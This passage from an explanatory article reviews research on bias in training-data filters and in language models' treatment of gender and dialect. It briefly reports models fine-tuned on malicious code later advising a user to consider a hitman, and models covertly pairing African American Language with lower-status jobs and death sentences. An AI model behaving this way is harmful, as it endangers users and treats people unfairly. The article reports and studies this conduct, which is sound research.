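An article's subject had a much bigger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The comparison of schools did not control for subject, so schools in rich areas may score higher partly because of what their students write about.

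Together, the facts about schools and their areas explained only 14% of the variation in average scores. The schools were also not a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The study gives good evidence of a modest preference for prosperous, urban places, but its data describe students' neighbourhoods rather than the students themselves.

Its clearest result is that the filter's scores don't match other common measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources got about the same scores. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

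### Home inspectors, correspondents and quilters

Many websites have an "About" page on which the owners introduce themselves. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used 10.3 million of these pages to find out whose text ten common filters tend to keep. Software extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country, and the filters then scored another page from the same site. The researchers did not try to infer race or gender.

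They imagined a developer who keeps only the tenth of the pages with the highest scores, and another who removes only the tenth with the lowest. A filter with no preferences would give about 10% for every occupation. The four quality classifiers gave very different figures:

| What the filter treats as good text | Occupation it kept most often | Occupation it removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (GPT-3) | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
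| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia (Meta's LLaMA) | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |

The filters mainly sorted pages by subject. Home inspectors may write good English, but few Wikipedia articles or popular Reddit links are about home inspection. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher.

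Nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, even on the same subject. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth, which may be surprising.

A country's location did affect what the language filters removed. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages connected with Eastern Asia as pages connected with Northern Europe, and Asian pages still scored lowest on English when the researchers controlled for subject. Sometimes the software misclassified English as another language because the page contained unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Other pages really were in two languages, like the hairdresser's, and a rule that discards whole documents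 deletes their English text too.

These figures probably understate the losses. The researchers had to start with pages that one language filter had rated as more likely than not to be English, so they never saw the pages it rejected. They also tested each filter separately, while in practice a page must pass several. The software identified the right country for about 91% of the sites, which is accurate enough to compare whole regions.

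The problem is harder for speakers of small languages. *KréyoLID* (2025) deals with French-based Creoles, a group of 10 to 20 languages with about 15 million speakers, which are difficult to identify in web data. As with rare microaggressions, even an accurate program will produce mostly false alarms because there are so few pages to find. If 100 of ten million pages are in one of these languages, a program that mislabels one in 10,000 of the others will return about 1,000 wrong pages. A developer who sees that may well leave the language out.

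### What a list of forbidden words removed

The word list used to filter C4 was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. Dodge and colleagues recreated C4 without the list to see which documents it had removed. They used a program to sort 100,000 of those documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

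The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the removed documents and judged 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several concerned same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled documents, however, were the kind of material the list is meant to remove.

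To study dialect, the researchers used a classifier that other linguists had built from 60 million tweets with known locations. By comparing the tweets with census data, it had learned which words are typical of neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or white residents. It measures whether a text resembles such tweets and cannot identify who wrote it. The list removed very different shares of each variety:

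| Variety of English, according to the classifier | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After this step, the classifier labelled 97.8% of C4 as white-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English. One likely reason for the high removal rate is that the list contains a form of a racial slur that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves with much less offence. But the figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, which a later study gives reasons to doubt.

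### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the same classifier on twelve corpora that anyone can download. In a few they could analyse only a sample. These are some of the results:

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
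| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, has the highest share of AAL. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, has the lowest, at about nine documents in a million. This ranking is consistent with stricter filtering removing more AAL, but the corpora also differ in their sources. The RedPajama-v2 figure is especially rough, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and the document counts printed with it work out to 0.39%.

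Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language (AAL) is underrepresented relative to the US population. That is almost certainly true, but population is only a rough guide to how much AAL to expect on web pages. Not all African Americans speak AAL, and many who speak it at home use mainstream English on a business website. To separate the effect of filters from that of people's own choices, researchers would need to know how much AAL was on the web to begin with.

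The researchers also checked whether the texts the classifier picked out contained AAL. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of those from C4. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts the classifier had rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%, where it was wrong most often. Many of the wrongly labelled texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The check covered only texts rated at 50% or more, which make up about a fifth of those the classifier picked out in C4. Because the classifier mislabelled some texts and nobody measured how much AAL it missed, the true share could be higher or lower than 0.07%.

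Even texts with features of African American Language (AAL) often misrepresent how people speak it. The annotators thought 51% of such texts in C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were company advertisements that imitated AAL ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). If about two fifths of the texts contain AAL and half of those come from native speakers, only about one text in five contains AAL from a native speaker.

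Song lyrics are another source of distortion. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words) with hip hop lyrics, and the share was nearly 15% before the word list removed some of them. Deas and colleagues consider these figures minimums because their collection of lyrics was incomplete. But eight tokens may be only five or six words, so some matches could be coincidences. Hip hop is an important part of Black culture, but the corpus doesn't label lyrics, so a model could learn that AAL speakers talk in everyday life the way rappers do in songs.

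Finally, the researchers tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. On web pages from RedPajama-v2, 13 of the 16 gave lower scores to texts classified as AAL than to texts in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. The lower scores may be partly due to junk misclassified as AAL, such as lists of search terms, which filters should discard, rather than to bias. The classifier had rated these AAL texts at 80% or more, but in C4, the AAL speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the texts with such ratings.

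A second test used texts more likely to be real AAL, including transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters rated the transcripts above both tweets and song lyrics. The test had no matching conversations in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters score AAL lower than mainstream English. Törnberg's method, which uses the same content written in both varieties, would test this better. The second test does suggest that the sources matter as much as the filters, because few transcripts of natural conversation are online for a crawler to collect, even though most of the filters rate them above tweets and lyrics.

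### Removing text about a group

A filter can also remove text about a group, no matter who wrote it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models to find out how developers filter harmful text. They identified eight strategies, from word lists to human review. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and seven other models mentioned no such filtering, and others described it in a sentence or two. Outsiders can therefore test only the filters that developers have published.

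The researchers tried seven of these on samples from a Common Crawl collection of August 2024. They identified people by looking up every name in Wikidata, a public database, so they counted only people notable enough to have an entry. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed:

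| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (Dolma) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women than of men, a result that Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise. Pornography is part of the reason. Among the Western women whose mentions these kinds of filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, and the differences were much larger. A developer who used both kinds of filter could end up with a corpus in which women have a larger share of the mentions than before.

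The quality classifiers also did not help filter out abuse. The one based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones.

### How often do filters flag transgender people?

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published an audit of four filters. They use the term "epistemic erasure" for the disproportionate removal of mentions of a group, which leaves a model with less to learn about that group. They found mentions of gender and region by searching for words such as "transgender" or names of nationalities, and by looking up named people in Wikidata. These are the percentages of sentences that each filter flagged:

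| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| A list of slurs (Hatebase) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Toxicity classifier (Dolma) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| Abuse classifier (HateBERT) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Only one filter, C4's word list, produced the large differences. The slur list and Dolma's classifier flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people.

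According to the audit, the percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they also don't mean that the list deletes three quarters of what people write about transgender people. This is why they are so much higher than the figures from Stranisci and Hardmeier, who had found that the list removed 2% to 4% of the mentions of named people on pages from the same crawl.

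The word list's higher percentage for transgender people doesn't prove that it removes more sentences about them. For example, if the filters together flagged 100 of 1,000 sentences about cisgender people and 50 of 1,000 about transgender people, the list would be responsible for about 48 of the first group (48.5%) and 38 of the second (76.8%). The audit's account also contains an error. If every sentence counted had been flagged by at least one filter, the four percentages for each group would add up to 100 or more, but for cisgender people they add up to 77. The direction of the finding is plausible, given how the list treats mentions of sexual orientation, but the audit doesn't show how much text about transgender people a corpus loses.

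The figure of 99.3% for Central Americans needs even more caution. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences behind it, but there must have been at least about 445 for one filter to flag 0.2% and another 0.4%. However, sentences from the same page tend to use the same words, so a few long pages of pornography could produce most of the effect, and the audit's margins of error are calculated as if each sentence were independent. Also, if only flagged sentences were counted, a group that the other three filters almost never flag would automatically score close to 100% on the fourth.

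Stranisci and colleagues also asked people to judge 500 of the sentences, and the annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a film review and described a drag queen based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. But there were only two annotators, both linguistics students, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46). The researchers had also deliberately chosen many difficult sentences, on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for everything the filters remove could be quite different.

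The students' reasons show why better software alone won't settle which text to keep. Their reason to remove 41 sentences, mostly advertisements for sexual services, was that the text treated sex workers as goods. Their reason to keep 22 similar sentences was that sex workers would otherwise disappear from the corpus.

### The case for filtering

A developer who kept everything would train a model on pornography, hate forums and many copies of the same privacy policy. Some of this material targets the people whose writing filters underrepresent. The AAL speakers who checked C4 found more inappropriate or stereotyped texts in the version not filtered with the word list, so the list apparently removed some of what it was meant to remove. But the speakers seldom agreed on which texts these were, so the comparison is only suggestive.

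Deas and colleagues note that most developers judge a filter by whether a model trained on the remaining text scores better on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. Popular benchmarks consist of things like academic exams and video captions, which contain hardly any AAL. A filter could therefore delete all the AAL in a corpus without lowering the score. Benchmark scores are a reasonable way to choose text for a model that has to answer exam questions or write reports, but they give developers no reason to keep AAL.

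Filtering for toxicity involves a more direct trade-off. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research in which this filtering led models to produce less unsafe text but lowered their benchmark scores. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for leaving some toxic text in. The researchers mixed clean text from C4 with posts from 4chan, a forum known for extreme content. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing. But when the researchers then steered the models away from toxic text, those trained on more of it ended up less toxic, perhaps because they had learned to represent abuse more distinctly. This is a reason to filter less, provided that the developer can be relied on to steer the model afterwards.

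Including more of a group's writing doesn't always benefit the group. Some people don't want companies to train on their work. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. A model needs to have seen AAL to understand it, but more advertisements written in imitation AAL wouldn't help.

### Choosing text instead of filtering it

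Some developers avoid most of the web and build a corpus from sources they have selected and checked. van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, did this for Dutch. They accepted only text whose licence allows any use, including commercial use, and tried to avoid sources with a lot of harmful or biased content. Their corpus contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch:

| Source | Billions of tokens | Share |
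|---|---|---|
| Documents of municipal councils | 14.1 | 39% |
| Other government, parliament and court documents | 9.0 | 25% |
| YouTube transcripts translated by machine | 6.2 | 17% |
| Old books, newspapers and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Sentences generated from Wikidata | 1.3 | 4% |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 5% |

The choice of sources excludes different text than the filters do. Wikipedia is missing because its licence requires anyone who adapts an article to share the result on the same terms. Reddit is missing because of its offensive content. The team also searched seven Common Crawl collections for Dutch pages with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a text under stated conditions. They found about 2.8 billion tokens, but only 37 million words remained after strict licence checks.

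Almost two thirds of the Dutch text comes from public institutions. A tenant's complaint to the council about a damp flat will mostly appear as a clerk's summary. Informal speech comes from YouTube, but a program translated it from English or Spanish. The archives contain much harmful text, which van Oort and colleagues kept for its historical value. For the GPT-NL model itself, the developers added about 25 billion tokens from Dutch news publishers and other partners, but they can't release that text, so outsiders can't examine it in the same way.

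The corpus is small enough for people to check what its filters do. The language filter rated dialects as "less Dutch" than the standard language and risked deleting them. The team ran the filter on a sample of each collection, read texts that scored close to the cutoff, and adjusted the cutoff before filtering the rest of that collection.

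## Do language models pick up the subtle patterns in their training text?

If a corpus rarely shows women as mechanics, a model trained on it may write few stories about female mechanics. To check, a researcher has to count how often female mechanics appear in both the corpus and the model's output. For years this was mostly impossible, because companies such as OpenAI keep their training text secret. Researchers could count words in Wikipedia or Common Crawl, but they had to guess how closely those counts matched a particular model's training text.

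In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released the language model OLMo together with Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens used to train it. The institute also released checkpoints, which are copies of its models saved at successive stages of training. Researchers can use these releases to compare the training text with a model's output and see at which stage the output changed.

### 220 jobs in Dolma and OLMo

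Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made this comparison for gender and work. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted words for women and men in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than for men. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about the same jobs. The base model had only been through pretraining. Developers had fine-tuned the second version (SFT) on example answers and trained the third (Instruct) further on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the mechanic", and the other two answered requests to describe a mechanic. The three versions produced over three million texts in total. The researchers discarded texts with words for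 both genders and counted a text as being about a woman if its gendered words were female.

Across occupations, the share of women in the base model's texts had a strong correlation with their share in Dolma. This held for every kind of prompt and for different settings of how randomly the program picks its words. After post-training, the correlation was only low to moderate. The table shows how far women's share moved from their share in Dolma, in percentage points:

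| Type of work | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Management | −5.8 | +17.8 | +44.0 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| All 220 occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Thaler and colleagues write that the base model amplifies gender bias and that it "de-amplifies" women. Both can describe the same result. Suppose women make up 25% of the people in the corpus's sentences about drivers and 14% of those in the model's stories. Women are de-amplified because their share has fallen by 11 points, and this amplifies the bias because the distance from an even split has grown from 25 points to 36.

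Distance from an even split can also mislead, because it doesn't show which gender appears more often. On the researchers' scale, which runs from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (only one gender appears), Dolma and the Instruct model both average 0.25. But Dolma leans towards men in most jobs and the Instruct model towards women, so someone who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that post-training had changed nothing.

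The base model's shift of 8.5 points may come partly from how gender was counted. In Dolma, "the mechanic handed her the keys" adds to the count for female mechanics, although the woman is a customer. Mentions of customers and relatives of both sexes pull the corpus figures towards an even split. The researchers discarded model outputs that contained words for both genders, which removed many such cases. The correlation is more reliable than the shift, because this problem affects all jobs and shouldn't much change which ones come out as most female.

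The fine-tuning examples don't explain why the Instruct model writes about so many women. In those examples, 61% of the gendered words near job titles were male, so a model that copied them would still write mostly about men. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the preference data had more influence. Both the preferred and the rejected answers leaned male, but the rejected ones leaned further (an average imbalance of 20.4%, against 12.8%). Because preference training makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, it can push a model towards women even when both sets of answers mention men more often. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

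### More women, but the same ranking of jobs

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (October 2026), Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through its post-training. They had four checkpoints write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying anyone's gender. Another model then classified the main character of each story as male, female or neither. This classifier was right 90.5% of the time on stories where the researchers had specified the gender.

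The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a last stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. If the base model wrote about women in half of its stories, the later versions would do so in 70%, 73% and 76% of theirs.

Occupation made a far bigger difference. If half of the stories about artists had a female character, under 1% of those about carpenters would, and 89% of those about secretaries would. Post-training raised the number of female characters but left the stereotypes about jobs in place.

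The fine-tuning data again do not explain the increase. They contain 7.7% more female words than male ones, so about 52% of the gendered words are female. A model that copied that surplus would multiply the odds of a female character by about 1.08, but the observed factor is 2.31. And when the 15 occupations appear in the data, the people in them are mostly men.

Some of the increase may come from the prompts. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received the opening of a story to continue, while the three later checkpoints all received the same request to write one. From the first to the last of those three, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36. The margins of error overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11 for the first, 2.14 to 4.62 for the last), so the steady rise after fine-tuning is uncertain.

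Even before post-training, OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked. The older OLMo had shown the opposite tendency. The two models learned from different text and the studies used different prompts, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

The researchers also found a subtler change that counting female characters would not reveal. In stories where they specified the gender, they measured how much the content varied from one story to the next. In the base model, stories about women varied more. Post-training made stories about women slightly more varied and stories about men much more varied, so the men's stories became the more varied ones.

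### A hospital model that contradicts its notes

ClinicalBERT is an older kind of model that fills in a hidden word in a sentence. Its developers made it by further training BERT, a general model, on notes from a Boston hospital. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested whether the model's associations between words and demographic groups match those in the notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "white male", and compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "refused" and "agreed" for each group. When the model reliably gave a word a higher probability for one group, Soetan checked whether the word was also more common in the notes on that group.

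Of the model's 32 reliable differences between patient groups, 21 were in the opposite direction from those in the notes. "Refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients and 7.8 times in notes on white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. The same reversal occurred with "requested" for Black patients of both sexes. Soetan concludes that the model produced most of this bias itself rather than inheriting it from the data.

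That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The paper lists only 17 of the 32 differences. Sixteen of those can be compared with its printed word rates, and 13 contradict them, but some of the contradictions rest on very little evidence. "Agitated" has a rate of 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for white patients. The printed rates fit a sample of about 13,000 words on Black patients, in which "agitated" would occur six times. One fewer occurrence would turn the contradiction into an agreement. The sample for Asian patients seems to be only about 2,100 words. For "compliance", the main table and the appendix give different groups the higher rate.

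The comparison itself is also a problem, because Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's file, but the model received only the text, which may not mention race. It could learn an association between "Black" and "refused" only from passages that contain both. It could also have kept associations from the books and Wikipedia articles on which BERT was first trained. The audit shows that counting words by group can be a poor guide to a model's behavior, but it doesn't rule out the training text as the source of the bias.

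### Same message, different dialect

People who think of themselves as unprejudiced may still judge a speaker by accent. Sociolinguists study this with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. They gave 12 models texts in African American Language (AAL) and in standard English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up", without mentioning race. They then compared how likely each model was to describe the writer with a given adjective:

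**score = log [ p(adjective | AAL text) / p(adjective | standard text) ]**

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the AAL text and 0.2% after the standard text, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference to the word's probability.

For three of the older models, the five adjectives most strongly tied to AAL included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three words were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. Training with human feedback widened this gap. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained this way, every leading adjective was positive when the prompt named race and negative when only the dialect suggested it.

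The models also matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard spelling can't explain it.

This is strong evidence that the models had the prejudice, but weaker evidence about where it came from. Hofmann and colleagues reason that people hold these stereotypes, so the training text must contain them. They didn't look for the stereotypes in a corpus, and they couldn't have done so for GPT-4.

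### Is the prejudice still there?

More recent models still show dialect bias, though the effects vary in size. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most differences in ratings were small to moderate. The largest was in how articulate the tweet was rated, while ratings for determination hardly differed. When the models saw both tweets in a pair together, as a program ranking job applicants might, the gaps generally grew, by about half for DeepSeek-V3.

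When Kondapally and colleagues also labelled the dialect of each tweet, bias in side-by-side comparisons increased in two of the three models. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, had found more favourable answers when race was explicit. The two findings may be compatible, because developers have trained models to speak well of African Americans, and a label such as "written in AAVE" (another name for AAL) may not trigger the same caution as an explicit mention of race.

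The smallest effects come from Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They tested ten open models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, with the writer presented as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They also measured perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises the model:

| Variety | Perplexity | Change in probability of negative adjectives |
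|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | −15% |
| Standard American English | 71 | baseline |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | +13% |
| AAL | 243 | +17% |

To see how large a change would be meaningful, Abdullah and Orji replaced the sentences with trivial facts, such as that the person likes red or blue. The dialects changed the scores only modestly more than these facts did. The better evidence is that the results were consistent across models, since all ten gave AAL writers more negative adjectives when describing them as possible roommates.

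Part of the effect may come from models handling unfamiliar varieties poorly rather than from prejudice. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely as descriptions of a roommate, which no single stereotype would explain. The varieties the models predict least accurately also get the worst adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. This is consistent with the scarcity of AAL in training corpora, but the correlation is based on only four varieties. Two native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences, but a language model generated them, so they may not reflect how Nigerians write.

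Post-training could also add to the problem. Developers often train the main model using a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which reward models tended to rate AAL texts lower and were on average 4% less accurate on them. A model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to avoid AAL, whatever its pretraining corpus contained.

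### The star student and the struggling one

The roles that models give characters in stories also reveal assumptions about power. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They wrote two versions of each of 50 everyday scenarios. For example, an American student excels in science class in one version, and a star student mentors a struggling one in the other. None of the prompts mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation, so the models had to fill these in.

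The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. Because people of different races share names such as Joy, they divided each name among racial groups according to the records of 27 million Florida voters. They found that members of minority groups were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to encounter a story that showed someone like them in a subordinate position than one with a representative or empowering portrayal.

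A ratio in the thousands can arise only if a group almost never appears in the better role, so it reflects the group's absence from that role more than how often the group appears as the struggling student. Such ratios are also unstable, because a few more stories about a brilliant Priya or Jamal could cut them sharply. The pattern can exist without any single story being objectionable. A verb lexicon would miss much of it, because "helped" gives the helper more power whoever the helper is, while the bias is in which groups are given which role.

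Shieh and colleagues couldn't compare the models' stories with the training text, because the companies hadn't released it. Researchers could make this comparison for an open model trained on Dolma by counting how often the stories in Dolma put people with these names in each role.

### From correlation to cause

OLMo learned about mechanics from its training text, so in one sense that text caused its stereotypes, but the correlation doesn't show which parts were responsible. They could be the sentences containing "mechanic" and "he". The link could also be indirect, as with "nurse" and "caring" in word embeddings, in which case editing the sentences about mechanics would change little. Nearly any large English web corpus would probably rank jobs in a similar order to Dolma, so the match doesn't show that anything particular to Dolma caused the stereotypes.

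The direct test is to change the training text and retrain the model. A researcher could copy the corpus, swap "he" and "she" in half of the copy's sentences about mechanics, and train one model on each version with identical settings. If the two models differed more than models trained repeatedly on the same text do, the edit would be the cause. Training a large model twice is very expensive, so researchers use small models or alter only the later stages of training.

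The most direct result concerns open abuse. In the 4chan experiment, adding more of the forum's posts to the training text made a model's writing more toxic. Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change what it writes about others. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write malicious code. The models then gave harmful advice on other subjects, including telling a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman.

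Kondapally and colleagues tried to reduce dialect prejudice in a small Llama model by fine-tuning it to give the AAL versions of tweets the same scores it had given the standard English versions. When tweets were shown one at a time, the gap in scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. When they were shown side by side, it grew for eight of the twelve. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that they got worse. The experiment shows that further training can change the prejudice, but this version did not reliably reduce it.

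Researchers can also start from a particular output and look for the training documents behind it. Searching the corpus for matching phrases works for quotations, but not for "the nurse said that she", which might match thousands of pages. Influence methods instead estimate how the output's probability would change if a given document had been left out of training. Each document slightly changes the model's internal numbers during training, so a program can check whether that change also makes the output more likely. The estimate is rough for large models, and the method suits rare facts better than subtle bias. If a million pages each made "she" very slightly more likely after "nurse", the ten most influential would look arbitrary, and deleting them would have almost no effect on the output.

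### Does the bias follow from the design?

Resnik argues that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. The argument begins with the training task. A model gets better by matching the probabilities of human text, and to match them well it has to pick up whatever in people's heads produced that text, including their prejudices. Nothing in the task tells it which patterns to leave alone. Resnik compares three statements:

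- Nurses work in healthcare.
- On the job, nurses often dress in blue.
- At a formal event, a nurse will probably be in a dress.

The first is true by definition, while the other two happen to be true of most nurses today. It would be fine to use blue clothing as a clue that someone is a nurse, but in most situations it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse and the man in a suit isn't. According to Resnik, a model learns all three the same way, as facts about which words occur together, and has no basis for treating the third differently.

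Post-training doesn't solve this, on Resnik's account, because it can't move the model far. In its usual form, it tries to maximise something like:

**reward for answers people prefer − β × distance from the pretrained model**

The number β sets how strongly developers penalise a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If β is too low, the model may produce gibberish that scores well. If it is high, the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, including prejudices. The people giving feedback also have biases, and norms change. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon, where pressing in one place causes a bulge in another. As a possible remedy, Resnik suggests a different kind of model that stores what a word means separately from what usually accompanies it.

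Resnik also answers objections from reviewers and colleagues. One was a request for evidence that biased models have harmed people in real use. Resnik found it surprisingly hard to locate systematic studies, since nearly all the evidence comes from tests like those of Hofmann and colleagues, but replies that drug companies delay products over laboratory evidence of possible harm. Another objection was that people are biased too. Resnik answers that we have long experience of human prejudice and know roughly what to expect from it, and that we can simply change a design, which we can't do with a society.

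The most serious objection is that a model might learn to tell the three statements apart. Resnik admits to having no proof that it can't, and text may contain the necessary clues. People often write about male nurses but hardly ever about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare, so exceptions help distinguish a definition from a tendency. People also write a great deal about why it is rude to assume that a woman is the nurse. A model that learns from everything people write will learn their objections to prejudice along with the prejudice, but the dialect experiments suggest that it often doesn't apply those objections when nobody has raised the subject.

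Resnik also doubts that good behaviour could count as evidence against the claim, because a model that behaves well might still have a hidden bias. Hofmann and colleagues give good grounds for this suspicion, but if no good behaviour can ever count against the claim, it becomes impossible to refute. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that training rewards a model for learning harmful patterns along with useful ones, and that the usual fixes leave many of the harmful ones in place. OLMo 3 is a good example, since post-training added women but kept the ranking of jobs.

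Resnik accepts that the argument depends on some assumptions. It covers general-purpose models trained on a huge, largely unselected mass of human text, and might not apply to a corpus that developers had chosen more carefully. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) takes up Resnik's claim and adds two other sources of bias, a model's architecture and its rules for picking words. If that is right, a model trained on an unbiased corpus could still be biased.

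### When models write the next corpus

People post chatbot output online, crawlers collect it, and later models learn from it. Some of the apparent African American Language in C4 already looks machine-written. Developers also use model-written text on purpose in post-training. The preference data for OLMo 7B Instruct consist of answers by other language models, so OLMo could pick up patterns from those models without the text ever appearing on the web.

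A loop like this could strengthen a bias or weaken it, depending on which models write the text. Suppose women make up 25% of the workers described in a corpus, and a fifth of the next corpus is model-written. If that text comes from a base model that writes about women 16% of the time, their share falls to about 23%. If it comes from a post-trained model that writes about women 52% of the time, their share rises to about 30%. Most people use post-trained chatbots, so the second case is probably closer to what happens on the web. The newer corpus would then look fairer in a simple count, but it could still contain almost no female carpenters. If the models behave like OLMo 3, its stories about women would also be more alike than its stories about men.

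Text that people write with a model's help can also carry the model's habits. The students who wrote career plans with a deliberately biased model picked up much of its bias, and none reported noticing it. If they had posted the plans online, a program that removes machine-written pages might well have kept them, because people wrote them.
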